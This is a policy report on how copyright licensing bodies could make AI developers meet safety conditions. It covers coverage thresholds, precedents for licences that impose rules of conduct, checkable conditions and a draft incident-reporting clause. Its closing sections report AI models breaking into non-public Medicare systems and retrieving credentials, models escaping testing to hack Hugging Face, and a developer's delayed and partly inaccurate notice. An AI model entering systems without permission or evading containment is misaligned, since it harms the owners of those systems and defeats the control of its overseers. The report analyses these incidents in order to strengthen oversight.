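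Neither clause binds a publisher that never joins. To recruit those publishers, a body could ask them to sign mandates that take effect only once enough others have signed, say the publishers of 80% of a country's regional newspapers. A publisher could then sign without the risk of being the only one demanding safety tests. The last few needed to reach the threshold could still hold out for special treatment, so the body should set the threshold somewhat below full coverage and offer everyone the same terms.

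Members can also leave. The Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025), a draft summary of replies from national governments, describes a body that had permission to license press publishers' online rights on behalf of both members and non-members. The culture ministry rejected its proposed fees, several publishers withdrew, and the body asked the ministry to cancel its permission. That dispute was only about money, and a safety condition that delayed income from AI licences could put a similar strain on a new body.

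A sensible mix for most founders would probably be a threshold drive in one narrow field, most-favoured terms for large publishers, and exclusive mandates for those with no direct deals.

### Extended licences in Denmark and beyond

An extended collective licence could help a licensing body gather enough works, because it also covers the works of people who never joined. Denmark approved the first one for AI on 8 December 2025. It allows the body, Tekst & Node, to license literary works for text and data mining and for use in AI tools (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). The approval covers only internal uses, such as teaching in primary schools, administration in educational institutions, and companies' own AI tools. It does not cover training a general chatbot for sale to the public. A safety condition in this licence would therefore mostly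 bind schools and employers, who have little control over how a developer tests its models.

Under the Danish scheme, an author who does nothing has no claim to payment for uses within the EU's mining exception, and the body cannot attach conditions to those uses. An author who opts out of the exception but does nothing else comes under the extended licence and is entitled to a share of the fees. To keep a work out of both, the author must also opt out of the licence.

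Extended licences are supposed to gather the works of authors who are hard to find or slow to respond. Where the mining exception covers training, these authors have probably not opted out of it, so developers would not need the licence to train on their works. Foged reports that a significant number of Danish rightsholders have opted out, after organisations such as the music body Koda and the publishers' association Danske Forlag advised their members to. A licensing body elsewhere would need a similar campaign before an extended licence added much to its corpus.

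Wolters Kluwer points out that an extended licence under the directive is valid only in the country that adopts it. A developer training for the whole EU would therefore need a licence from each country. If only Denmark's carried a safety condition, the developer could move its training to another country. Developers that already have direct licences might also have to pay twice for the same works.

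In November 2024 Spain's government published a draft decree for extended licences covering generative AI, but withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work once its author had opted out. It did not explain how they could do this for a model already on the market, which might need complete retraining.

An EU-wide licence would remove the border problem but would require new legislation. Most governments that took a position in their replies to the Council of the European Union liked the idea of extended licences, provided they were voluntary and specific to a sector. Four governments reported that collective bodies supported extended licences but rightsholders were divided, partly because the system includes people unless they opt out. A safety condition would add to the disagreement, since a novelist who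 never joined the body might accept its payments but object to its bargaining over AI safety on the novelist's behalf.

### Developers that decline

Even a body with good coverage needs someone to buy its licence. Twenty governments answered the Council's questions about AI licensing in 2025, and half knew of no licences for generative AI in their countries. Several reported that collective bodies wanted to negotiate but developers did not, and one government blamed this for the lack of a working market. In another country, collective bodies publicly reserved their members' rights against mining and received no response. LexisNexis' *EU AI training and copyright* (2025) reports the same complaint from most respondents to an earlier questionnaire, sent in January 2025.

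Much of this evidence comes from rightsholders, who have an interest in describing developers as unreasonable. It is also a year old, and some developers have signed since. Even in 2025, three governments reported that music bodies had made collective agreements with AI companies or expected to soon. Still, the evidence is hard to dismiss because so many reports from different countries are similar.

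Developers can also bypass a collective body by dealing with its members individually. One online service has agreements over press publishers' online rights, covering more than 5,000 publications in 24 EU countries. Most of the agreements under these rights that governments knew of were individual ones, often on the service's own standard terms. An AI developer could offer publishers similar agreements without any safety condition.

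A developer may have perfectly good reasons to decline, as the invented one shows. Suppose that having the corpus delivered in clean files, with permission, is worth $20 million a year to it, compared with collecting the works itself. The licence also protects it from being sued over them. If *p* is the chance that it would otherwise lose a $1.5 billion copyright case that year, it signs when

$20 million + *p* × $1.5 billion ≥ $50 million + $15 million.

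The right-hand side is the fee plus the cost of meeting the safety condition. The two sides are equal when *p* is 3%. (The 22% threshold in the previous section was for a five-year licence and left out the value of the files.)

| Chance of losing $1.5 billion in a year | Value of the licence | With the safety condition, at $65 million | Without it, at $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $170 million | Signs | Signs |
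| 3% | $65 million | Indifferent | Signs |
| 2% | $50 million | Declines | Indifferent |
| 1% | $35 million | Declines | Declines |

At 10%, the developer gains enough from the licence to accept several more conditions that each cost as much as the safety condition. At 1%, the developer would decline the licence even without the safety condition. Between 2% and 3%, it would accept only if the body dropped that condition.

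The developer's odds depend largely on courts and legislatures. Wolters Kluwer reports that in March 2026 the European Parliament called for a presumption that developers have infringed copyright if they don't disclose what they train on. A law like that would raise *p*, and a victory for developers in an American appeals court would lower it.

When *p* is 2%, the body can still get a deal if it either cuts its fee from $50 million to $35 million or drops the safety condition. The fee cut would cost a publisher with 5% of the corpus $750,000 a year, while dropping the condition would cost members nothing. Unless members care a good deal about AI safety, they will prefer to drop the condition, so a weak licensor will give up its safety conditions first.

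A more valuable corpus would do more to preserve the condition than writing it into the members' mandates. If the founders did that, negotiators could not trade the condition away, but the developer would decline the deal. If licensed delivery were worth $35 million a year to the developer instead of $20 million, the body could charge the full fee and keep the condition even at 2%.

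## Study earlier licences that imposed rules of conduct

Licensors in several fields have tried to control how their customers behave. Universities have written labour standards into licences for clothing that carries their logos, and some songwriters have kept their music out of political campaigns. The closest precedents for a safety condition are the collective AI licences now on sale, licences for AI models and gene-editing patents, and agreements on access to genomic data. Most of these set rules that nobody has publicly enforced.

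### Terms of the collective AI licences

CLA's most detailed AI terms apply to companies that use AI tools, not to developers. Under CLA's *Business Licence Information Pack* (2025), staff may paste a chapter, an article or 5% of a publication into a generative AI tool if the publisher has opted in. Most of the conditions protect sales of the original works. Outputs must not compete with those works, and outputs shared outside the company must cite them and contain no substantial part of them. Copies must stay on a network that only authorised people can use.

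Two of the terms have little to do with copying. Licensees may not use the works or the outputs to create "abusive, illegal, harmful" material. The licence also lets a company republish a few magazine articles on its website, but CLA can order their removal if it considers the site materially associated with, for example, political campaigns or militaristic content. A collective body therefore already judges its customers on grounds other than copyright. But neither term concerns how anyone built or tested the AI tool, and the licence does not define "harmful".

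On paper, CLA has strong powers to enforce these terms. It can audit a licensee's records and systems twice a year at the licensee's expense. If it finds a material breach, it can give the licensee notice. If the breach is not remedied within 14 days, CLA can end the licence or suspend it until satisfied that the breach will not recur. A licensee in breach also loses its indemnity, which is CLA's promise to pay legal costs and damages if a rightsholder sues over licensed copying. A training licence could likewise remove the indemnity from a developer that skipped its safety tests, before the licence itself was suspended.

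CLA can also change the terms on 30 days' notice, and a customer that objects can leave only on the licence's next anniversary. So if its members agreed, CLA could add a safety condition to every business licence within about a month.

There is no public record of CLA suspending a customer for breaching its AI terms, and many customers probably break them without noticing. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025) cites CLA research finding that 82% of professionals used other people's content in prompts, but only 24% reported a strong understanding of their AI tools' terms. The law firm adds that posting an output on social media is likely to breach the licence, because most platforms train AI on what users post.

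Developers need a different licence. CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* offers terms tailored to each customer, with an indemnity. It advertises "ethical" use but does not mention safety tests. CLA (2024) had earlier published principles for the "safe" development of AI, but they concern copyright, creators' choice and pay, transparency, attribution and authenticity.

Publishers in the UK scheme can choose which works to include and whether to allow training, fine-tuning or retrieval, according to Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*. More than 250 had opted in when Books+Publishing ran *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme*. If CLA can record consent for each purpose, it could presumably also let a publisher license its works only to developers that meet a safety condition. Other members wouldn't have to adopt the condition, but a developer that refused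 it could still license their works.

The licensor can withdraw less under the American licence. CCC's *AI Systems Training License Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licence as "rights-only", which means that developers must lawfully acquire the works themselves. The licence does not authorise scraping. If it were suspended, a developer would lose permission to use the works but keep its files, and would lose very little if a court considered the training fair use.

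CCC also excludes outputs "in the style of" an author. Copyright does not protect style, so here a collective body is asking for more than the law gives its members. But CCC describes such outputs as outside the licence, which is weaker than a promise by the developer not to produce them. If an imitation needs no permission, leaving it out of the licence may not stop anyone. A safety condition worded the same way would have the same problem, because a developer doesn't need a copyright licence to skip a safety test.

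STIM asks the most of developers. Its *License for AI services* requires them to label generated music as AI-made, make sure it does not erode the royalties paid for conventional music, and hire a STIM-approved attribution provider to analyse which songs influenced each output. STIM initially wants these analyses every month, but calls the method "relatively new and untested" and plans to pay rightsholders by another measure where it proves unreliable.

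A safety condition could copy two parts of this arrangement. First, an outsider approved by STIM does the checking, so STIM does not have to take the developer's word or build the expertise itself. Second, a developer that retrains its model needs a new licence, so it would have to pass a safety test again before each new version.

STIM has tried these terms only on willing customers. According to Music Business Worldwide, it launched with two start-ups and what it called "a deliberately limited repertoire". CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* describes the first start-up, Songfox, as a service that lets fans make covers and AI-generated songs legally. Songfox could hardly offer that service without a licence, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what a large general-purpose developer would accept.

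A licensor can also reward good conduct through the payment formula. Guaglione reports that payments in the Internet Licensing Collective's scheme take into account how an AI product uses the content and whether it credits the publisher.

The table sorts the published conditions by what they regulate.

| Subject | CLA business licence | CCC training licence | STIM AI licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extracts only, with no training or fine-tuning | Lawfully acquired works, for training only | Training on licensed music, with a new licence for each retraining |
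| Outputs | No competing products, and no substantial extracts outside the company | Short answers and quotations, but no near-copies or imitations of an author | Must not erode royalties for conventional music |
| Attribution | Citation in outputs used externally | None published | Regular analysis by an approved provider |
| Security | Secure network, with no bypassing of technical protection | None published | None published |
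| Bearing on safety | No harmful content, and no passing off outputs as human work | None published | AI label on outputs |

### Licences that restrict what people do with a model

Many developers have attached rules of conduct to their own models. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), the most common kind of behavioural-use licence, let people download and adapt a model but prohibit listed uses, such as spreading disinformation or writing malware. They govern the users of a finished model, not its developer.

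These licences spread quickly. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) reports about 41,700 repositories using them in January 2024. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025). Almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1% (roughly 79,000) had behavioural-use terms and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The earlier paper had found behavioural terms on more than 20% of models by about the end of 2023, so if the counts are comparable, these licences grew in number but lost share to open-source ones.

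McDuff and colleagues found almost no way to check whether anyone obeys the terms. Code scanners can detect a model in a product but are much worse at showing how the product's owner uses it. Watermarks and model fingerprints might eventually help trace a model. For now, a university group that releases a model would struggle to learn of a violation, and no court had tested the clauses when the paper was written.

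The terms also tend to disappear as people build on each other's work. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application removed restrictive clauses by relicensing on permissive terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), by the same researchers, traced chains from dataset to model to application. Where every link declared a licence, only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application preserved a behavioural licence. Of the 321 such applications built on StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 had dropped its terms.

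These figures describe labels, and a dropped label does not prove that anyone used StarCoder for a prohibited purpose. The original licence may still bind an application's maker who never mentions it, but a person who downloads the application cannot learn of the prohibition. Jewitt and colleagues could study only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and do not know whether the rest are better or worse.

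The earlier step, from a dataset to the model trained on it, would matter more to a licensing body, and 55.8% of the machine-learning licences carried over there. These datasets were mostly free to download and no one checked how they were used afterwards, so a body that signs a contract with each developer should do better. It would still have to require developers to pass the terms on to their customers if it wanted to control what those customers do.

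Meta's experience suggests that more money and lawyers don't solve the problem. Its terms for the Llama models prohibited military use, yet Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army used Llama to build a tool with possible military applications. In a Reuters story carried by Daily Maverick (2024), Meta called any such use unauthorised, but the company had few ways to stop it because anyone could download the model. Days later Meta announced an exception to the ban for American national security agencies and their contractors.

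The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, provides the nearest precedent for a conduct rule on training data. It first released Dolma, a large text corpus, under a licence that restricted how people could use it and anything they built with it. It later moved Dolma to a licence without behavioural terms, which McDuff and colleagues note let the institute release OLMo, a model trained on Dolma, under a standard open-source licence. The original terms had therefore limited how the institute could license its own model. A collective body does not train models, so it would not face quite the same pressure to drop such terms, but its members might if they wanted to build products with AI companies.

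### Patents with ethical limits

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. In 2016 it licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto for use in agriculture. The licence barred Monsanto from using CRISPR to make gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population by passing it to nearly all offspring instead of half. It also barred Monsanto from making sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new ones every year, and from using CRISPR on tobacco for commercial products. A patent gives its owner more control than copyright gives an author, because a patent owner can forbid others to use an invention even if they develop it independently.

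There is no public record of a breach or a sanction. The prohibitions would have been fairly easy to check, because a company cannot secretly sell a new kind of seed to thousands of farmers. But Monsanto had already promised in 1999 not to commercialise sterile seeds, and it was not a tobacco company, so it probably gave up little. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence that the licence changed its behaviour. Compliance with a safety condition would also be weak evidence if the condition required only tests that developers already ran.

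The Broad Institute also excludes editing human embryos from its commercial licences. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but no patent owner is known to have taken action against him. Licence terms bind people who want a licence, and He was not trying to sell a product that required one.

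Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped to devise gene drives based on CRISPR, proposed to license the gene drive patents only to researchers who disclosed their planned experiments before starting. He worried that an organism escaping from one laboratory could alter a species everywhere. Scientists usually keep their plans secret until they publish, so nobody outside the laboratory could warn them of a mistake.

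Esvelt's plan to use patents to make gene drive researchers disclose their work resembles a safety condition more closely than any other case here, because it concerned how people develop a risky technology. Its timing was a weakness, because an inventor cannot sue over a patent until it is granted, and two biologists in San Diego published a working gene drive in fruit flies in 2015, while the patent was still pending. American law gives academic researchers almost no exemption from patents, but many European countries allow experiments on a patented invention, so the rule would have reached some laboratories and not others. A team that ignored it could also have hidden its work until publication, when disclosure would have come too late to help. There is no public sign that anyone has used the patents to enforce disclosure.

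### Controlled access to genomic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has gone further and punished people for breaking its rules. It holds genetic and health data from many research participants. A scientist who wants the sensitive parts must describe a project to a committee, which checks it against what the participants agreed to. The scientist and their institution must both sign an agreement. Approval normally lasts a year, and the scientist must report on the work to renew it.

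Since January 2025, NIH has required users of controlled-access genomic data to attest that the computers holding it meet a federal security standard. In March 2025 it told them not to share generative AI models trained on the data, or keep them after the approved project ends, because a model might reveal its training data. NIH could notice if a researcher posted such a model online, but it would have much more trouble finding one left on a private server and would mostly have to rely on the institution's word.

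In the best-known sanction, Bryan Pesta, a professor at Cleveland State University, lost his access to NIH data. He had used the data in a 2019 paper he co-wrote on genetic ancestry and intelligence, and other academics complained about the paper. NIH concluded that he had used data in ways it had not approved. The university dismissed him in 2022, and he sued, arguing that it had punished him for controversial research.

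Outside readers exposed this breach because the researcher had published the results under his own name. A company that trained a model on the same data without disclosing it would have been much harder to catch. It also helped that Cleveland State had signed the agreement, because this gave the university its own obligations, and it could impose a heavier penalty than NIH could. But the sanction came after publication, and withdrawing access to the data did not remove the paper from circulation.

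### What made a rule enforceable

How well a licence's rules of conduct work seems likely to depend on whether users can get the same material elsewhere, whether the licensor can detect a breach, and how much enforcement would cost the licensor.

| Case | Could users get it elsewhere? | Could the licensor see a breach? | What would enforcement cost the licensor? | Known sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
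| CLA business licence | Often, though usually without permission | Partly, by audit | One customer's fee | None |
| STIM AI licence | Not with permission for the same songs | Yes for outputs, if attribution works | Fees from one of very few customers | None |
| RAIL and Llama terms | Yes, once someone had downloaded the model | Rarely | Legal fees and goodwill among users | None in court |
| Broad Institute patents | Partly, through other patents and methods | Yes for products on sale | Royalties and legal fees | None |
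| Esvelt's disclosure plan | Yes, where research was exempt or a patent not yet granted | Usually only after publication | Legal fees against laboratories with little money | None |
| NIH genomic data | Rarely | Yes for published work | Very little, since access is free | Access withdrawn |

NIH had the advantage on all three features, and it is the only licensor in the table with a documented sanction. This is consistent with the features mattering, but six cases cannot establish how much each contributes. NIH is also a government agency whose grants universities depend on, which may explain their cooperation better than anything in the data agreement. The lack of a known sanction does not prove that a rule failed, since licensees may have complied or settled a dispute in private, and the collective AI licences are too new to have much of a record. The RAIL figures show more firmly that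 tens of thousands of licensors can adopt a rule without anyone gaining the means to enforce it.

A collective body would differ from NIH most in how much income it could lose by suspending a licensee. If CLA suspends a business with ten employees, it loses £190.13 a year before tax, based on its current rate card. Suspending the invented developer would cost a collective body $50 million a year. If that developer were its only customer, members would lose all their AI income to enforce a safety test, and the developer would know this. If the body had ten customers of the same size, suspending one would cost members 10% of that income.

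A new body will probably start with one or two large customers, so it would need savings before it could credibly threaten to suspend a licence. If it held back 10% of the developer's fee, it would have $25 million after five years, enough to replace six months of payments during a suspension. The novelist who earns $2.78 a year would give up about 28 cents of it. A publisher with 5% of the corpus would give up $250,000 a year, before commission and any share owed to its authors, and would probably want a say in when the body used the money.

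## Choose safety conditions that a licensor can check

A new licensing body has little control over how many developers sign up, but it can choose safety conditions that it would notice a developer breaking. If its founders write a promise about each danger of AI, they will tend to end up with terms like "develop AI responsibly", which no licensor could show that a developer had broken. They would do better to list specific conditions and drop or redraft any that fail one of four tests.

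### Four tests for a candidate

A safety condition should address a real risk, so its supporters should be able to describe an accident or misuse that it would make less likely or less harmful. Requiring a yearly statement of a developer's values would fail this test.

An outsider should be able to observe compliance. The outsider can be an assessor with access to the developer's records, but there must be evidence to check, such as a log, a dated notice or a test result.

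Two assessors should reach the same verdict on the same evidence. Founders can test this by giving two assessors 20 made-up compliance files. Suppose each assessor passes 80% of the files and they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Two people who each passed 80% of files at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the assessors' agreement is only 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the condition probably needs redrafting.

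Finally, the condition should apply to every licensee on the same terms. Some bodies are legally required to treat licensees equally, and any developer will resent a rule that seems aimed at it. Complying may cost some licensees more than others, but whether the condition applies should depend on a published fact, such as a developer's revenue or whether its model can use the live internet.

These tests often conflict. Paperwork is easy to observe and agree on but does little to reduce risk. Assessors are most likely to disagree about the most important question, which is whether a model is safe enough to release.

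### Six candidates

| Candidate condition | Evidence an assessor would need | Who could supply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the corpus and the model's weights | Register of devices that hold them, access records, results of simulated attacks | A computer security auditor | Means nothing for weights that a developer publishes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Each dated version, and a record for each promise | Anyone for publication, an auditor for the rest | Developers choose their own promises |
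| Have outsiders test each model before release | Signed statement of the version tested, the dates and the access given | The testing organisation | Misses models that a developer uses only internally |
| Report incidents by a deadline | Internal incident log and dated notices | An auditor and the organisations affected | A developer that does not look has nothing to report |
| Let outside evaluators in after release | Applications, replies and dates of access | The evaluators | The developer may pick friendly ones |
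| Bar named uses | Records of what customers do | Mostly the developer alone | Breaches are rarely visible |

Security is probably the easiest condition to justify to members, because a thief who copies the corpus takes their works too. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run it without the developer's safeguards. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists controls that a body could copy. They include keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting the weights, and checking at least every six months who can access them. A register is easier to check than "adequate" security, on which two assessors could disagree. The code's security duties end once a developer publishes the weights, so a body would need a separate rule for protecting the corpus that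 every licensee could follow.

A safety framework is a developer's account of how it will test for severe dangers and limit them. Anyone can check that a developer has published one, but it is harder to tell whether the developer follows it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog, complained that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments and had not done so. Outsiders could notice this because the promise was to publish something. A condition that holds developers to their own frameworks would also be hardest on those that promise most. The licensing body could reduce this problem by listing a few dated commitments that every framework must contain.

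A condition on testing before release should cover whether a test took place, how long it lasted and what the testers could see, because assessors can agree on these facts. It should also require the developer to disclose the results. It should not require the model to be "safe", since the licensing body would then have to settle arguments between experts. The EU code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and the body could adopt that figure as a minimum.

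Requiring developers to give independent evaluators access after release has an unusual advantage, because an evaluator who is turned away can complain to the licensing body. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A licensing body could require the same and publish an address for complaints.

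Bans on specific uses are the hardest conditions to check, for the same reasons that behavioural-use licences have been so hard to enforce. A licensing body could instead require developers to ban those uses in their own customer terms and keep a record of complaints and responses. An assessor could check that developers had done this, though the requirement might have little effect.

Corpus security and incident reporting look like the best conditions for a first licence. Testing before release concerns larger risks, but it depends on having enough good testers.

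### Borrow a standard or write one

A licensing body that writes its own safety standard can tailor it to its members, but it would be negotiating technical details with companies that understand them much better. A developer that licensed from several bodies might also face a different standard from each. Adopting an existing standard avoids most of these problems, and many developers will already be following it.

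The main candidates are the EU code and two state laws. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, has the text of California's law in *California SB 53* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine summarises New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

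| | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Computing used in training | Presumed to cover models above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Framework | Developers adopt one, follow it and notify the EU's AI Office | Developers with revenue over $500 million publish one and comply with it | Same duty from revenue of $500 million |
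| Outside testing before release | Required, with exceptions | Large developers disclose how far they used it | Large developers disclose how far they used it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | State Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

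The code has the most demanding requirements for developers, but much of its wording would fail the test of agreement. Terms like "appropriate", "adequate" and "state of the art" make sense when an expert regulator can discuss them with a developer over several years, but they work less well when a copyright body has to decide whether to suspend a licence. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code also leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A copyright body would do better to borrow the requirements it can check against a number or a date, such as the 20 days of testing, and leave the rest to regulators.

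The licensing body should also copy the law's wording into the licence instead of referring to the law. DWT warns that the California and New York laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge. If a licence merely required compliance with New York law and a court struck that law down, the licence would lose its safety condition. The laws may also become stricter. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that California's governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules after AI agents broke into outside systems this summer. A fixed text, reviewed at each renewal, would protect the body against repeal and let it adopt improvements.

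### What a licence adds to a legal duty

A safety condition can be useful even if it repeats a legal requirement. A regulator may lack the staff or the will to act, and under California's law as enacted only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A licence gives a second organisation a reason to check and a penalty of its own. It can also go further than the law. Neither state requires a safety framework from a developer with revenue of $100 million, and neither law covers a developer that trains all its models below the computing threshold.

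A licence can also require disclosure of information that isn't public. Incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised totals. A licensing body could require a certificate that a particular developer reported on time.

A condition that overlaps with existing law also costs the developer less. Suppose the law already makes the invented developer do $12 million of the $15 million of safety work. The condition then adds only $3 million to the $50 million fee. With licensed delivery worth $20 million a year and a possible loss of $1.5 billion in court, the developer would sign if it put its yearly chance of losing at 2.2% or more, instead of 3%. But the body's leverage then secures only $3 million of new safety work and a second check on the other $12 million, and that check is useful only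 if regulators would otherwise miss breaches.

### The Medicare break-in

Incident reporting is a good worked example because a recent case has a detailed timeline. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. It asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

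Emails later tabled in the Australian parliament give the timeline, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The break-in took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review, and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. That was 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

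| Deadline | Notice due by | Days earlier than the actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days from discovery | 27 August | 14 |
| 5 days from discovery | 17 August | 24 |
| 72 hours from discovery | 15 August | 26 |
| 15 days from the break-in | 4 July | 68 |

A 15-day deadline like California's would therefore have saved about two weeks. Those two weeks matter because the agency did not confirm the hole in its system until 15 September, and anyone else who found it before then could have used it. But most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything. A 72-hour deadline would have saved only another 12 days, so a licensing body should care at least as much about how soon developers look for incidents.

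California's law would probably not have required any report of the Medicare case. It covers incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage. New York's law uses the same definition, and nothing known about the Medicare case meets it.

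The same gap appeared in July, when OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face. California's law did not cover that incident either, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to European authorities, not to an Australian agency with a security flaw in its website.

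### A clause on incident reporting

A body could close these gaps with a clause like this one:

1. An incident occurs when a model that the Licensee develops or runs, including in internal training or testing, (a) enters a computer system or obtains non-public data without permission from whoever controls it, (b) disables or evades the Licensee's monitoring, or (c) contributes to a death or serious injury.
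2. The Licensee shall keep records of every run in which a model can reach the internet, and shall search them for incidents within 30 days of the run.
3. Within 15 days of having reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, the Licensee shall notify the Assessor and any affected organisation, even if its investigation is unfinished. If the Licensee did not carry out the search on time, the 15 days run from the date when the search was due. If life is in imminent danger, the Licensee shall notify a public safety authority within 24 hours.
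4. The notice shall state what the model did and when, which systems and data it reached, and what the Licensee does not yet know. The Licensee shall send it to the organisation's security team. If the team does not acknowledge it within two working days, the Licensee shall notify the national cybersecurity agency.
5. The Licensee shall correct any error in a notice within five days of finding it, and shall send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.
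6. Each year the Assessor shall test the Licensee's search, compare its incident log with its notices, and certify to the Licensor how many incidents occurred and how many notices were late. The certificate shall not include confidential details.
7. A report made on time is not in itself a breach of this licence.

Paragraph 2 would have made the biggest difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI would have had to search the records of the June run by 19 July. If the search had found the break-in that day, the notice would have been due by 3 August, 38 days before the actual email. Without paragraph 2, a developer would benefit from not looking, because the notice deadline runs from discovery. The 30 days are a guess at what is practical, and developers would probably argue for longer, since OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

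Paragraph 3 requires a notice before the investigation ends because OpenAI waited to notify agencies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Early notices will contain more mistakes, so paragraph 5 requires corrections. Even the September email contained a serious mistake. It told the agency that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

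The clause would not have prevented the break-in or made the Australian government respond much faster. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's security team saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. Paragraph 4 might have saved a day or two by sending the notice to the right people, but a licence cannot control how a government department passes on a message.

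A deadline also doesn't guarantee punctual reports. Services Australia must itself report data breaches to the privacy regulator. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 such reports over seven years, which found that the agency had made 71% of them 50 or more days after learning of the breach. Paragraph 6 therefore requires the assessor to compare the discovery and reporting dates.

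The clause does fairly well on the four tests. It concerns a risk that has already caused harm, and an assessor can check compliance using logs and notices. Assessors should mostly agree on dates but might disagree about what counts as "permission", since some websites expose data by accident. OpenAI's models also used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and the company says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. A licensing body could ask two assessors to judge this case before finalising the wording.

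Treating developers equally is harder. A developer whose models never connect to the internet would have almost nothing to search, which seems fair because its models pose less of this risk. But a developer that publishes its weights cannot see what other people's copies do, so paragraph 1 covers only models that the licensee develops or runs, and the search covers only runs it can record. The words "develops or runs" would need tightening to make clear that the duty excludes copies run by other people.

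### Certificates and the auditors behind them

Copyright bodies lack expertise in AI safety. CLA's staff, for example, know how to survey photocopying and divide fees, but they aren't qualified to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A licensor can instead ask for a certificate from someone with the relevant expertise, as STIM does for attribution. The licensor's staff then need to check only who signed the certificate, which model version and dates it covers, and what exceptions it lists.

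This answers the objection only if competent and independent assessors exist, and in 2026 there are few. An early draft of California's law would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. An Assembly committee delayed that requirement until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow, and the enacted law left it out. New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. When the law doesn't require audits, auditors have less reason to hire and train staff.

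The EU code allows for the shortage too. A developer can go without outside testing if it has searched for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then take the added uncertainty into account. A licensor that copied this exception should ask to see the call and the replies, because a developer could make the job so unattractive that nobody applied. A *Position Statement* by interface, a think tank, called for a scheme to accredit assessors before the code was final. A licensing body could use a list of accredited assessors if one existed, and would otherwise have to rely on assessors' past work and qualifications.

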